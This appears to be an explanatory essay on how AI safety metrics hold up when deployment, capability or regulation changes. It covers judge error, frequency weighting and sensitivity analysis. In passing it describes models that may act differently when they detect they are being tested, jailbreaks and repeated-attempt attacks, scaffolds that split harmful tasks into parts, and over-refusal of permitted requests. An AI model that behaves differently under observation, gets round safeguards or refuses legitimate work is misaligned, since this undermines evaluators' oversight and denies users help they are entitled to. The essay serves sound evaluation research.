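# How well AI safety metrics hold up when deployment, capability or regulation changes

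## What a safety metric claims and what can change around it

AI safety metrics are numbers that developers, evaluators and regulators use as evidence about how dangerous or safe an AI system is. One of the most common is the refusal rate, the share of harmful requests in a test set that a model declines. The 2025 *Claude 4 1 System Card*, from the AI developer Anthropic, reports that Claude Opus 4.1 gave harmless responses to 98.76% of requests that break the company's usage rules, compared with 97.27% for the previous model.

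In a chat product that receives a million requests a day, the 95% model would answer about 50 harmful requests daily if one request in 1,000 were harmful, and about 500 if one in 100 were. Both estimates assume that users word their requests much as the testers did, and that the product runs the model with the same instructions and filters. They also treat each request as a one-off. The same 95% refusal rate could mean that every prompt gets through independently 5% of the time, in which case someone who sends the same request ten times has a 40% chance of at least one answer. It could also mean that the model always answers the same 5% of prompts and always refuses the rest, in which case repeating a request makes no difference.

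### From the property to the decision

Anyone who bases a decision on a test takes six steps. They name a construct (the property they want to measure, such as resistance to misuse), collect test items, run the model on them (elicitation), score the outputs, aggregate the scores into one number and apply a decision rule to it. Each step needs an assumption. *The Benchmarking Epistemology* (Freiesleben and Zezulka, 2025) expresses the general form as M(F) ∧ A → I, meaning that measurements M on a set of models F support an inference I only together with assumptions A. It compares the steps to spans of a bridge, where one failed span can undermine the conclusion even if the others hold.

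Using the construct means assuming that its definition captures what people are worried about. *Comparison requires valid measurement* (Chouldechova, Cooper and colleagues, 2026) gives a deliberately silly counterexample, in which an unsafe response is defined as one that contains the word "hibiscus". Testers could measure that with perfect accuracy and learn nothing about safety. The usual definition, that a safe model refuses harmful prompts, is far better, but researchers dispute it too.

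The prompts in a safety test have to represent the requests its conclusion covers. Chouldechova and colleagues reread 160 prompts that an earlier study had classed as violations of AI companies' policies, and found among them a request for tips on using adult dating apps. Of the ten political prompts, they judged one a clear violation of OpenAI's policy, seven borderline and two harmless. The earlier study had reported success rates above 0.80 for attacks in that category on GPT-3.5 and GPT-4, and presented them as a failure of safeguards. In some of the attacks counted as successes, the models were probably answering questions that the policy allowed.

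Elicitation assumes that testers run the model as its users will. Yu, Engelmann and colleagues (2026), in *How Should AI Safety Benchmarks Benchmark Safety?*, reviewed 210 safety benchmarks and found that 68% rely on isolated single-turn exchanges, though most people use chatbots, and especially agents, over several turns. Results can also depend on the system prompt, which contains the operator's standing instructions. In Anthropic's tests, Claude Opus 5 handled harmful requests better on claude.ai, where the system prompt includes safety guidance, than through the programming interface without a system prompt.

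Scoring usually falls to a judge, a language model that labels each output. The assumption is that the judge applies the definition correctly, and makes the same errors on every model under comparison. The second half is easy to overlook. Write α for the true share of attacks that succeed, TPR for the share of real successes that the judge recognises, and FPR for the share of failures that it wrongly counts as successes. The score that testers should expect is then:

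TPR × α + FPR × (1 − α)

Chouldechova and colleagues give an example of two systems that each fail against half of all attacks, with a judge that is right 80% of the time on both. The judge would be expected to count 46% of attacks as successful on one system and 60% on the other. A true positive rate of 0.76 and a false positive rate of 0.16 on the first system, and rates of 0.90 and 0.30 on the second, would produce these scores. A reader would conclude that the first system is clearly safer, when the only difference is in the kinds of errors the judge makes.

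An average hides choices about how cases are counted, and anyone who relies on it assumes that those choices suit the decision. In one study that Chouldechova and colleagues examined, one attack method had a success rate of 0.89 and another 0.31, but the two rates measured different things. The researchers had taken the best of 392 responses to each prompt for the first method and only a single response for the second. If a model answers a prompt 1% of the time, the probability that it will answer at least once in 392 tries is 0.98.

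Averages also don't account for how often each type of request comes up. Yu and colleagues multiply the share of prompts that a model fails to refuse by the frequency of such requests in logged chatbot conversations. Claude 3 Haiku refused 97.8% of self-harm prompts and 95.1% of hate and toxicity prompts. After multiplying by frequency, they estimate about 1 unrefused query in 100,000 for self-harm and 7 in 100,000 for hate and toxicity. The calculation assumes that real requests are as easy to refuse as the benchmark prompts, and the paper's results for two other categories don't match its own inputs, so the method is more useful than the reported figures.

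The decision rule comes last. Freiesleben and Zezulka say any such rule should reflect the actual costs and benefits, treat subgroups fairly and cause no wider damage once people adopt it. No test result can establish that a rule does this. Someone has to argue why 95% is enough and 94% is not, and the conclusion will be different for insults than for weapons.

When a score stops working, it helps to know which part of the evaluation failed. In *Adversarial Pragmatics for AI Safety Evaluation*, Reynolds (2026) separates the reference (what the model ought to have done), the model's behaviour, the scorer's judgments and the category each item falls into, and argues that each can fail while the others are fine. Even a complete record of the test settings does not show which of these a change has affected. Reynolds tried the scheme on only 18 items with his own provisional labels, so it is best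 used as a checklist for diagnosis.

### The main types of metric

| Metric | What the number is | What a reader also needs to know |
|---|---|---|
| Refusal rate | Share of harmful requests that a model declines | How often it declines harmless ones |
| Attack success rate | Share of attempts to elicit prohibited behaviour that succeed | How many tries count as one attempt |
| Benchmark accuracy | Share of test items that a model gets right | What a model would score by always giving the same answer |
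| Composite score | One number that combines several metrics | The weights |
| Time horizon | Length of task, in skilled-human time, that a model completes with a stated probability, usually 50% | Which tasks, and whose working time |
| Compute threshold | Amount of training computation above which a rule applies to a model | How closely computation tracks danger |

Refusal rate and attack success rate rarely add up to 100%, because attackers disguise their requests and many studies allow them repeated tries. The *Frontier Hazard Tracker*, a public record of model tests by the security company Gray Swan, specifies the number of tries in its measure for chemical and biological misuse, which is the chance of a break within one attempt. That figure is not comparable with a best-of-392 rate, which counts a success if any of 392 attempts works.

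Composite scores exist partly because a model can easily do well on a single metric in a useless way. Artificial Analysis' *Toward a safer future* (2026) introduces a Safety Index built on five evaluations. The index averages the refusal rate on harmful requests with the compliance rate on harmless ones, because a model that refused everything would come top on refusals alone. Refusals get more weight because the harms covered are serious. The choice of weights can change which model ranks higher. In an invented example, model A refuses 99% of harmful requests and answers 70% of harmless ones, while model B refuses 90% and answers 95%. If refusals count double in a plain weighted average, B scores higher, by 91.7 to 89.3. If they count fourfold, A scores higher, by 93.2 to 91.0.

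Time horizons and compute thresholds are less directly tied to harm than the other metrics. A time horizon measures capability, and it bears on safety only through an argument about what a system could do with long tasks. A compute threshold requires no observation of behaviour, so a developer can work out which side of it a model falls on before the model has answered any prompts. This makes the threshold easy to apply, but its relevance to safety depends almost entirely on the assumption that more computation means more danger.

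### Validity, reliability and invariance

The educational-testing theorist Michael Kane argues in *Validating the Interpretations and Uses of Test Scores* (2013) that validating an interpretation or use of a test score means evaluating how plausible the claims based on it are. Whether a benchmark is valid therefore depends on how its score is interpreted or used, and the same benchmark can be valid for one purpose and invalid for another. The claim that a model declined 95% of a set of prompts under given settings needs little support beyond an accurate scorer, but the claim that it is safe to offer to teenagers needs evidence about teenagers, the product and what happens after a bad answer.

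Kane also argues that support for a reading does not carry over to a use based on it, and that when readings and uses change over time, the evidence they need changes too. In Kane's view, the consequences of a use also matter, and bad ones can make it unacceptable.

Freiesleben and Zezulka describe another account, which they call the correspondence account, that treats validity as a property of the test. A test is valid if the construct it is meant to measure causes its scores. They regard this as compatible with Kane's account, since the correspondence account describes what validity is and Kane's describes how to argue for it. Kane's account is more useful here because a new product or law can undermine a conclusion drawn from a test even if the test hasn't changed.

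Reliability is a narrower property, meaning that repeated measurements give about the same result. A judge that mistakes every polite answer for a refusal may reliably report the same incorrect refusal rate, such as 95%, every day for a month. Confidence intervals and larger samples help with random variation, but they don't correct this kind of error.

Measurement invariance concerns comparisons between groups. *Position* (2025), which argues against giving AI systems tests designed for humans, uses a definition that Meredith published in 1993:

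F(X | ξ = y, g) = F(X | ξ = y)

Here X is the score, ξ the underlying property and g the group. The condition requires the distribution of scores to be the same in every group for test-takers with the same true level y of the property. For AI tests, a group may be a family of models or a language version of the test. The judge that scored two equally vulnerable systems at 0.46 and 0.60 violated this condition, even if its labels were consistent from day to day.

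Translation can also break invariance. *An LLM-Native Psychometric Instrument Reveals a Self-Report--Behavior Gap Across 25 Models* (2026) cites a finding by Xie and colleagues that scores on human psychological scales shifted by 5–20% between translated versions of the same item. The effect may not be the same size in safety tests, but the same problem arises. If a model refuses less often in Thai than in English, it may be less safe in Thai, or the translation may have made the prompts milder. *Does Item Response Theory Generalize Across Languages?* (2026) reports no known systematic application of cross-language invariance testing to language-model benchmarks, so the question is open for most published comparisons.

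### What changes after the test

The most obvious thing to change is the deployment context, which includes the users, their languages, the tools a model can reach, and the scaffold (the software around a model that splits up tasks and calls tools). A model that refuses a harmful task stated in full may carry out its parts if a scaffold passes them on one at a time. Even testers who try to match real use have to choose which users to imitate. Artificial Analysis tests closed models through their developers' own services, but it runs open-weight models, which anyone can download, on local machines without safety classifiers (separate filters that block requests or answers). This setup suits its aim of imitating someone motivated to misuse a model, but a company that runs an open-weight model behind its own filter should expect a different refusal rate.

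The same safety score means something different when a model is more capable. Yu and colleagues compare GPT-2 with GPT-5, which can produce harmful outputs, such as weapon designs, that GPT-2 could not. Failing to refuse 5% of harmful requests is therefore a nuisance in GPT-2 but possibly a catastrophe in GPT-5. More capable models may also recognise that they are being tested, which researchers call evaluation awareness. The commentator thezvi, in *GPT-6.2 Astra and Sol*, quotes OpenAI's finding that GPT-6.2 Astra showed more signs of this than GPT-6 Astra. Evaluation awareness does not prove that a model behaves differently in tests, but it weakens the assumption that the model behaves the same way in ordinary use.

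Regulation mainly affects the two ends of the chain, the construct and the decision rule. Where a law or company policy governs an output, Chouldechova and colleagues treat the true criterion as an expert's ruling on whether the output breaks that law or policy. If the rules change, the same saved answer can go from acceptable to prohibited even though the model has not changed. A legislature can also move a threshold, or attach consequences to a number that had been a research result. Developers then have a reason to train towards the number, which may stop reflecting the property it was meant to measure, a problem known as Goodhart's law.

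In practice these changes happen together. Anthropic adjusted Claude Fable 5.1's safeguards to block fewer legitimate uses than Fable 5's did at launch. Any comparison of the two products therefore reflects changes in both the safeguards and the model.

### Values, rankings and decisions

A metric can give a wrong value, rank models wrongly or lead to a wrong decision, and one of these failures can occur without the others. The clearest example of only the value changing comes from image recognition. Freiesleben and Zezulka describe how Recht and colleagues built a new ImageNet test set using the original procedure and tested well-known models on it. The models did about 11–14% worse, but their ranking stayed the same. The original scores could therefore still be used to pick the best model, but they were too high to show whether a model met a required level of accuracy.

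Rankings are less stable across tests of AI agents. Wang, Han and colleagues (2026), in *Safety, or Just Capability?*, scored 18 models on three agent-safety benchmarks. Llama-3.1-8B ranked safest on the benchmark that measures whether an agent carries out harmful tasks, but last on the share of harmless activity records it recognised as harmless. Neither result is wrong, because the benchmarks cover different behaviours, but a buyer would be misled by treating either one as an overall safety score for agents.

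A change in a score changes a decision only if the score crosses the required threshold. If the required refusal rate is 94%, a model that falls from 95% to 93% now fails, but if the requirement is 80%, it could fall to 85% and still pass. If every model drops by the same 12 points, all of them may fail a fixed standard even though their ranking is unchanged. If a regulator raises the requirement from 94% to 97%, a model that scores 95% fails even though its score hasn't changed.

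A metric is fragile if a plausible alternative scenario, or an equally defensible way of measuring, changes its value, the ranking it produces or the decision based on it. Sensitivity analysis tests for this by recomputing the metric under changed assumptions. How much each change matters depends on how the metric is used. A researcher tracking progress may need only a stable ranking, while a regulator enforcing a legal limit needs a stable value.

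### Real change and measured change

If a system's behaviour differs between two settings, a good metric should give a different value for each, so a change in the value does not always mean the metric is faulty.

*Longitudinal Tracking of BioTIER Performance* (2026), by the biosecurity organisation SecureBio, contains several examples. BioTIER is a set of 542 biology prompts written by specialists, some of which a model should answer for general users and some of which it should refuse. When SecureBio reran the test on Google's Gemini 3.1 Pro, the refusal score had risen from 46% to 74%. The refusals had at first all been soft refusals by the model, but now nearly all were blocks by an API-level classifier. SecureBio infers that a filter around the model was added or made stricter, which seems the most natural explanation. Because the product had become more restrictive, a metric that stayed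 at 46% would have been defective.

Changes can also go the other way, or affect only one of the two measures. Grok 4.7's refusal score fell from 88.5% to about 80% in roughly a month. Claude Opus 5.5 kept refusing about 99% of the hazardous prompts, but the share of permitted questions it answered rose from 37.3% to 56.7% between October 29 and November 5, 2026. The refusal score alone would not have shown this change, which fits Anthropic's statement that it had been reducing false alarms in its classifiers.

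The two equally vulnerable systems also scored differently, at 0.46 and 0.60, but that 14-point gap had nothing to do with behaviour. The size of a shift does not show whether behaviour or measurement caused it. Testers can find out by keeping one part of the chain fixed while they vary another. If the score changes when a different judge rescores the same saved responses, the scoring must be the cause. If testers keep the prompts, judge and aggregation fixed and change only the system prompt, a difference larger than the variation between repeated runs points to behaviour, provided that the judge errs equally often in both settings.

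Rescoring requires the saved responses and often a detailed record of how each one was produced. Many published studies do not supply that record. Chouldechova and colleagues found that definitions of attack success were often ambiguous and that the accompanying code often omitted how it was calculated. They had to run new experiments for their own case study because the logged data from the old ones was insufficient.

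## How scenario-based sensitivity analysis tests a metric

An invented example shows how to recompute a metric under alternative scenarios. A company is choosing between two models for a public chatbot, and its testers sort harmful requests into blunt ones and ones disguised as fiction or professional questions. Model A gives a harmful answer to 2% of blunt requests and 20% of disguised ones, while model B does so for 8% of each. The test set has 100 requests of each kind, so A fails on 11% of the set and B on 8%. Anyone who sees only these totals will choose B.

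### The procedure, step by step

The company first states that it will choose the model with the lower failure rate and launch it only if that rate is at most 5%. Neither model meets that limit on the equal mix.

It then lists the assumptions behind the totals, following the chain from construct to decision rule. Several are easy to accept for now: the judge scores correctly, users ask only once, and the model has no tools. The assumption that users send as many disguised requests as blunt ones is harder to defend, because nobody at the company believed it. The testers wrote 100 of each to get equally precise results for both.

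Every alternative needs a reason. Logs from an earlier product can supply one, as can a small pilot or a bill before parliament. Suppose the company's logs show that 95% of harmful requests are blunt and 5% disguised. If q is the share of category-2 requests, the failure rates are:

A(q) = 2% + 18% × q

B(q) = 8%

At q = 0.05, A fails on 2.9% of harmful requests and B still fails on 8%. The company checks the value, the ranking and the decision separately, and all three change. A's failure rate falls by about three quarters, A now ranks above B, and the company can launch A, whereas before it could launch neither model. B's score is more stable because it is the same under every mix, but that does not make B the safer model.

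Next the company looks for the assumption responsible for the result. In this example only the mix changed, so the cause is already known, but when several assumptions change at once, finding the one responsible is most of the work.

Finally, it looks for the break-even points, the values at which the conclusion changes. A and B tie when category 2 makes up one third of harmful requests, and A meets the 5% limit only while category 2 is at most one sixth. These points are often more useful than a single recomputed score, because the company doesn't need to know the exact share. If one engineer thinks it is 3% and another thinks it is 10%, their disagreement doesn't affect the decision, since A meets the limit at both values. The tie at one third doesn't affect the launch decision either, because both models are over the limit by then.

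Sampling error widens the break-even points into ranges. With 100 prompts, a measured failure rate of 20% is compatible with a true rate of about 12% to 28%, so the largest share of disguised requests at which A still passes is between 12% and 30%. A rule change can reduce the margin even more. If a regulator lowers the limit from 5% to 3%, A passes only while category 2 is at most 5.6% of requests. A's pass was robust under the old limit but is fragile under the new one, because the company estimates that share at 5%.

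### One change at a time, or all combinations

Suppose the company also plans to let the chatbot read uploaded documents, and testers find that A with this tool fails on 40% of disguised requests instead of 20%. The company also wants to know what happens if disguised requests rise from 5% to 15%. Model A's failure rates are then:

| Share of disguised requests | Without the tool | With the tool |
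|---|---|---|
| 5% | 2.9% | 3.9% |
| 15% | 4.7% | 7.7% |

The approach that takes the least work is to start from the expected case and change one assumption at a time. Adding the tool gives 3.9% and raising the share gives 4.7%, so A passes both checks. A fails only when both changes happen together, because the share and the failure rate multiply each other, and this approach never tests that case. Many safety metrics have this form, so changing one assumption at a time can easily miss the cases that matter most.

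A full grid computes the metric for every combination of assumptions. For ten assumptions with three options each, varying one at a time needs 21 results, while a full grid needs 59,049. Reweighting the categories takes no new data, and rescoring saved answers takes only another pass by a judge, but a new tool or system prompt means running the model again. A sensible compromise is therefore to run a full grid over the weights and scoring choices, and repeat it for a handful of product settings.

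A large grid of results is hard to read as a table. Simonsohn, Simmons and Nelson (2015), in *Specification Curve*, proposed a plot with one dot for each result and marks below it showing the choices that produced it. They worked on social-science data, and their best-known test concerned a published claim that hurricanes with feminine names kill more people than those with masculine names. Critics had proposed other ways to analyse the data in four letters to the journal. Simonsohn and colleagues identified five decisions, such as which storms to leave out and how to score the femininity of a name, and combined the defensible options into 1,728 specifications. The estimated effect of a feminine name ranged from one fewer death to 12 more. Most estimates pointed in the direction of the original claim, but only 37 supported it individually.

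The last step is a joint test, in which the analyst shuffles the names among the hurricanes, so that any link between name and deaths is due to chance, and recomputes all 1,728 results. Repeating this many times shows what the whole curve looks like when there is no effect. A safety tester could similarly shuffle the model labels on saved answers and check whether the gap between two models, across all specifications, is larger than chance would produce. The test would not catch a judge that favours one model's style, because that preference would itself create a gap between the models.

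A closely related method, multiverse analysis, runs an analysis on every data set that reasonable processing choices could yield. This definition comes from Steegen and colleagues (2016), as reproduced in *Making Uncertainty Visible* by Linde, Sun and colleagues (2026). FORRT's glossary entry *Specification Curve Analysis* cites the suggestion that specification curves differ from multiverse analysis in their plots and their use of statistical tests. *Making Uncertainty Visible* groups eight such methods under the label "multiverse analysis". One of its case studies recomputed a finding about which countries' media report on China, using 144 combinations of choices. Every estimate was positive, as in the original study, but some of the intervals around them included zero. A single yes-or-no verdict on robustness would have hidden that only the direction of the finding was robust, not its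 certainty.

Safety researchers have begun to borrow these tools. *Safety Under Scaffolding* (2026) includes an exploratory curve of 384 specifications. *ASSERT* (2026), a pipeline for auditing generative AI, cites work on both methods, and the evaluation organisation METR has tried alternative statistical models for its time horizons. The effort required may become less of an obstacle. *Many AI Analysts, One Dataset* (2026) argues that large numbers of AI agents, each analysing the same data, can map the range of results without anyone listing the specifications by hand. But someone with a preferred answer could also run many agents and publish the most convenient result, so the paper recommends publishing the agents' exact prompts alongside the code and data.

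Plots show which choices go with high and low results. Variance decomposition puts a number on it. For an assumption X and a metric Y, the usual measure is:

S = Var(E[Y | X]) / Var(Y)

The numerator is the variance of the average results for each setting of X, and the denominator is the variance of all the results. If we treat the four cases in the table for model A as equally likely, the request mix accounts for 61% of the variance, the tool for 31%, and the combination of the two for the remaining 8%. Michaela Saisana, Andrea Saltelli and the OECD's handbook on composite indicators use this approach for indices such as country rankings, where the weights and scaling are open to dispute.

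These percentages depend heavily on the ranges that the analyst allows. If the company had considered a rise in disguised requests to only 7%, the tool would account for 80% of the variance and the mix for 17%. Variance is also a poor guide to decisions, because a metric can vary widely without crossing the limit that would change the decision. For a composite score made of two metrics, it is often simpler to find the break-even weight, at which two models score the same. In the earlier invented index, the model that refused more scores higher than the more helpful one once refusals count about 2.8 times as much as answers to harmless questions. A buyer can decide whether refusals matter that much without knowing any variances.

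Researchers at the RAND Corporation developed Robust Decision Making for long-term planning when the people involved cannot agree on probabilities. Analysts run a proposed strategy through many possible futures and search for the conditions under which it fails. They then describe those conditions as simply as they can and look for a change to the strategy that would prevent the failure.

For the company, the strategy is to launch model A. The model breaks the 5% limit once disguised requests exceed about 17% of harmful ones without the document tool, or about 8% with it. The company might then monitor the share of disguised requests after launch and switch the tool off if that share reaches 6%. It can set this rule without estimating how likely any of these futures is. For safety metrics, that is a big advantage over a plot of specifications, though someone still has to choose which futures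 to search.

### Weighting failures by how often people make each request

The request mix matters in real evaluations too, and Yu and colleagues make the most direct attempt to account for it. Their review of 210 safety benchmarks found that 79% rely on binary pass/fail rates, 81% cover only risks their designers defined in advance, and 34% document what they leave out. Only 36 of the 210 distinguish degrees of harm, and 14 of those include a principled reason for their scale. While 94% include some acknowledgment of uncertainty, mostly in disclaimers, 89% use a fixed dataset. The reviewers coded the papers by hand and ask readers to treat the counts as indicative.

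As a formula, the frequency weighting that they recommend is:

calibrated frequency = (1 − refusal rate) × prevalence

Yu and colleagues took refusal rates from *AIR-Bench 2024* (2024), a benchmark built on risk categories from government regulations and company policies. They took prevalence, the share of real queries that fall into a category, from *WildChat* (2024), a million conversations from people who got free access to ChatGPT in return for letting researchers record them. In those logs, sexual content accounts for 5.93% of queries, violence and extremism for 0.79%, hate and toxicity for 0.14%, and self-harm for 0.05%.

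Claude 3 Haiku refused 80.6% of the sexual prompts and 84.8% of the violent ones, so it looks about equally safe in both categories on the benchmark. But the formula gives 1,150 unrefused queries per 100,000 for sexual content and 120 for violence, almost a tenfold difference. The mismatch mentioned earlier is in an older version of the paper, where the table's inputs gave about 900 and 150 for these categories. Swapping the two refusal rates above gives the same figures, so the older table probably listed each rate under the other category. In the current version, the formula matches the printed results in both categories for all 20 models.

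Yu and colleagues say that the calibration preserves the ranking of models. That is true within a category, where it multiplies every model's failure rate by the same number, but the ranking can change when someone combines the categories, as a buyer who wants one number for a product would. In their data, a plain average over the four categories puts Claude 3 Opus ahead of Llama 3 8B, a small open-weight model, while weighting by prevalence reverses that order.

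A second source of prevalence makes it possible to check whether this is a quirk of one set of logs. *LMSYS-Chat-1M* (2023) is a collection of a million conversations with 25 models, which its creators ran through OpenAI's moderation tool. The tool flagged 3.4% of conversations for sexual content, 0.95% for violence, 0.36% for hate and 0.09% for self-harm. Applying both sets of weights to the same refusal rates gives:

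| Model | Failure rate, plain average of four categories | Failures per 1,000 queries, *WildChat* weights | Failures per 1,000 conversations, *LMSYS-Chat-1M* weights |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude 3 Haiku | 10.4% | 12.8 | 8.2 |
| Claude 3 Opus | 14.9% | 20.0 | 12.6 |
| Llama 3 8B | 17.1% | 13.7 | 9.4 |
| GPT-4 Turbo | 24.0% | 23.4 | 15.4 |

The values fall by roughly a third from one set of logs to the other, but the order of the four models stays the same. The table leaves out the separate harassment category in *LMSYS-Chat-1M*. Counting harassment as hate narrows the gap between Opus and Llama to 14.5 against 13.2 but does not close it. The change in ranking therefore depends mostly on whether the values are weighted by real use, and much less on which of these logs supplies the weights.

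The result depends mainly on sexual content, which makes up 86% of the relevant queries in *WildChat*. Opus refused 68.8% of the sexual prompts and Llama refused 80.2%, but Opus refused more than Llama in the other three categories. If those three keep their relative sizes in *WildChat*, the two models tie when sexual content is about 28% of the total. The plain average gives it a weight of 25%, just below the tie point.

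The sums treat every failure as equally bad, so they don't show that Llama is the safer choice. A reader may well think that an unwanted erotic story matters less than help with self-harm or violence. With the *WildChat* weights, Opus catches up once a failure in the other three categories counts about 15 times as much as one on sexual content. With the *LMSYS-Chat-1M* weights, it catches up at about 5 times. At a ratio of 10, Llama is therefore still ahead on the first set of logs, but Opus is ahead on the second. As in the corner of the grid, changing the logs alone does not affect the ranking, but changing the logs and the severity together can.

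Both sets of logs come from unusual users. Yu and colleagues acknowledge that *WildChat* has sampling biases and offer their estimates only as rough magnitudes. *LMSYS-Chat-1M* reports that most visitors to the website were hobbyists and researchers trying out models. It also reports that the moderation tool missed some harmful conversations, and it counts a conversation as unsafe if any message was flagged, including the model's. Its figures therefore reflect both what people asked for and what 25 models, many of them with little safety training, wrote in response.

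A more basic problem is that the two factors in the formula may describe different requests. *AIR-Bench 2024* counts a refusal as the correct response because its prompts state their harmful purpose clearly. A moderation tool also flags love scenes in novels, and writing one is not necessarily a failure. Multiplying the failure rate on blunt prompts by the prevalence of everything the tool flags could therefore overstate the harm by a wide margin. It could also understate the harm if real users are better at disguising what they want.

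*AIR-Bench 2024* gives 0 for harmful compliance, 0.5 for an ambiguous answer and 1 for a refusal, and counts only the 1s towards the refusal rate. The formula's "1 − refusal rate" therefore counts an ambiguous answer the same as harmful compliance. The results that Yu and colleagues use for Google's Gemini models were collected with the adjustable safety filter turned off.

### From frequency to damage

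Yu and colleagues take the formula one step further, in a calculation of what copyright violations might cost a chatbot company. They take a platform with 1,000 daily users and about ten queries per user, or 3.65 million queries a year, and multiply by four estimates:

- About 1% of queries in *WildChat* use well-known jailbreak prompts (wordings meant to get round a model's safeguards).
- GPT-4 Turbo failed on about 0.6% of copyright requests in jailbreak prompts on another benchmark, HarmBench.
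- About 2 in 1,000 alleged infringements lead to a lawsuit, judging by the ratio of US copyright cases to takedown notices.
- A typical award of statutory damages is $31,591.

Rounded to powers of ten, the result is about $10,000 a year. Without the rounding it is about $13,000.

Varying one input at a time shows how uncertain that figure is. Yu and colleagues report that awards two standard deviations below and above the typical one, on a logarithmic scale, are $345 and $2.9 million. Using those awards in the calculation gives estimates of about $140 and $1.2 million. No plausible correction to the failure rate would change the estimate nearly as much. If a better attack raised the rate tenfold, the estimate would rise to about $130,000, still far inside the range that the awards alone produce.

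Using a typical award also biases the result, because expected liability depends on the mean award, and a few very large awards pull the mean far above the midpoint of a logarithmic scale. If awards followed a log-normal distribution with the spread that Yu and colleagues report, the mean would be about $400,000 and the expected liability about $165,000. Real awards may not follow that distribution at its upper end, so this estimate is no more trustworthy than the one based on a typical award. Still, the choice between them changes the expected liability by a factor of 13, even when all measurements of the model stay the same.

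Other inputs are more ordinary guesses. Yu and colleagues had no data on how many jailbreak queries concern copyright, so they used the figure for all jailbreaks, which probably makes the estimate too high. They also point out that people can ask for copyrighted text without jailbreaking, which would make the estimate too low. They present the exercise as an illustration of how a failure rate turns into a loss, and it works well as one. A company that wanted to reduce its uncertainty would learn from it to study court awards before paying for more model tests.

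### Who decides which alternatives are reasonable

Every method described so far starts from a list of alternatives, and the choice of list can affect the result more than anything else. Simonsohn and colleagues include a specification if it is consistent with the theory under test, statistically valid and not redundant. They accept that competent researchers will disagree about which specifications qualify. They say a specification curve still helps to distinguish disagreement about which specifications are valid from cases where researchers agree on the valid set but published different results from it. In the hurricane case, they argue, nobody needed to settle the wider dispute, because the original finding lost statistical significance after almost any arbitrary change within the original study's approach.

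Del Giudice and Gangestad (2021), in *A Traveler's Guide to the Multiverse*, object that most published analyses of this kind barely explain why the options they include are equally good. If an analyst treats five two-way choices as arbitrary when one option was better each time, only 1 in 32 of the resulting specifications, or about 3%, uses the better option throughout. With three options per choice, the share falls to 0.4%. Readers can learn very little about the effect from the median of such a collection, and the large number of results makes that median look more trustworthy than it is.

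Del Giudice and Gangestad give an example from research on teenagers' well-being and screen use. The researchers measured well-being with a full 25-item questionnaire and also included more than 15,000 shorter combinations of its items in their analysis. Del Giudice and Gangestad put the reliability of the full questionnaire at about 0.80 and that of a single item at about 0.14, where 1 means no noise. The shorter versions were therefore bound to show weaker effects.

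Del Giudice and Gangestad sort decisions into three types. A decision is Type E if there are principled grounds for treating the options as equivalent, Type N if there are grounds for treating them as unequal, and Type U if nobody knows enough to say whether they are equivalent. Only Type E decisions belong in an ordinary multiverse analysis. Type U decisions need an openly exploratory one.

The scheme transfers well to safety metrics. Choosing between two random draws from the same pool of prompts is Type E. Choosing between a judge that agrees with experts 90% of the time and one that agrees 70% of the time is Type N, if the experts labelled the same kind of answers. In that case, including the worse judge for balance only adds noise. Choosing whether to count an ambiguous answer as half a failure or a whole one is probably Type U.

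Some alternatives do not belong in the same analysis because they change the question. Simonsohn and colleagues later argued that results with and without a given covariate, a background factor that a statistical model holds constant, answer different questions, although they had varied the covariates in their own 2015 analysis of the hurricanes. Similarly, in safety testing, a model behind a strict filter and the same model without one are two systems, each with its own true failure rate, so a median over both describes neither system. Results from different scoring choices can therefore appear on the same plot, but each deployment scenario needs a separate one.

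Del Giudice and Gangestad are right that dubious scenarios distort summaries, and anyone who reports a median or a share of specifications has to answer their objection. It has less force against break-even points. If the company lists every condition under which model A breaks the limit, an absurd one wastes some of the reader's time, but the reader can cross it out without affecting the rest of the list.

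Missing scenarios are harder to spot than absurd ones. A developer that chooses its own scenarios can leave out those in which its model fails, and the analysis will look just as thorough. Simonsohn and colleagues suggest that researchers register their whole set of specifications before they see the results. Linde and colleagues recommend using a small set of the most important choices to save computation. They also want researchers to register this set, because selecting the choices can steer the result. A stronger safeguard for a safety metric would be to let an outside evaluator add scenarios after the developer has registered its own.

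### Probabilities and futures

The number of scenarios that a model passes depends on which scenarios the company tests, so it can't be read as the probability that the model will pass. If the company tests model A with shares of disguised requests from 0% to 100% in steps of 10 percentage points, A meets the 5% limit in 2 of 11 scenarios. If it tests shares from 0% to 10% in steps of 1 point, A passes all 11. Turning such a count into a probability requires evidence about how likely each scenario is, which the company lacks.

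Recomputing a metric cannot cover a scenario that nobody has thought of. Yu and colleagues recommend modelling scenarios for hazards that people know about but do not yet understand, and open-ended exploration for the rest. They also suggest borrowing safety factors from engineering. A deployer would multiply a benchmark failure rate by some margin before comparing it with a limit. In the invented example, A's estimated 2.9% would stay within the limit with a factor of 1.7 but exceed it with a factor of 2. Any particular factor is hard to justify. Benchmark failure rates are not always lower bounds on the risk in deployment, although Yu and colleagues would treat them that way. A test full of expert attacks may well produce more failures than ordinary customers do.

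Scenarios of the future are harder to apply to a metric than to a policy, because a metric has to be recomputed with numbers. Readers can consider how a licensing law would work if a few companies controlled all advanced AI, or if anyone could run it at home, without calculating anything. But to recompute a refusal rate for a world in which most requests come from other AI systems, an analyst has to specify what share of those requests would be harmful, how they would be worded and how often a system would try again after being refused. These are all guesses, and a detailed scenario can make them look better founded than they are.

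In their recomputations, Yu and colleagues apply recorded conversations to existing models, and the curves in *Safety Under Scaffolding* show different analyses of results already collected. Neither constructs a future and estimates what the metric would be in it. Break-even points are the most promising way to start, because an analyst can calculate how much the request mix, the number of retries or the legal limit would have to change to flip a decision before constructing any future. The analyst can then ask whether any believable future contains a change of that size.

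## Experiments that change how a model is deployed

Some researchers ask the same model the same questions in several deployments, because reweighting saved results cannot show how a model behaves once it has tools, a longer conversation or other software around it.

David Gringras, a doctor studying public health at Harvard, did this on a large scale in *Safety Under Scaffolding*. He took six models as their developers offered them in February 2026 and gave them 2,617 questions from four benchmarks:

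- BBQ (800 questions) tests for social bias. The model reads a short passage about some people and either picks one of them or answers that the passage doesn't say.
- TruthfulQA (817 questions) tests whether the model repeats common misconceptions.
- XSTest and OR-Bench (500 prompts, used as one benchmark) test whether the model refuses the right requests. It should answer 375 of them and refuse 125.
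- A sycophancy test (500 questions) describes a user with firm opinions and checks whether the model picks the answer that this user would like.

Each model answered the questions in four set-ups. With direct access, it got the question in a single call. In the ReAct scaffold, a common agent design, it reasoned in steps and could use a calculator, a scratchpad and a text search over the prompt. In the multi-agent scaffold, a second copy of the model criticised the first answer, and the first copy could revise it once. In the map-reduce scaffold, the model split the question into sub-questions. Separate calls, known as workers, answered these without seeing the original question, and a final call that did see it combined their answers.

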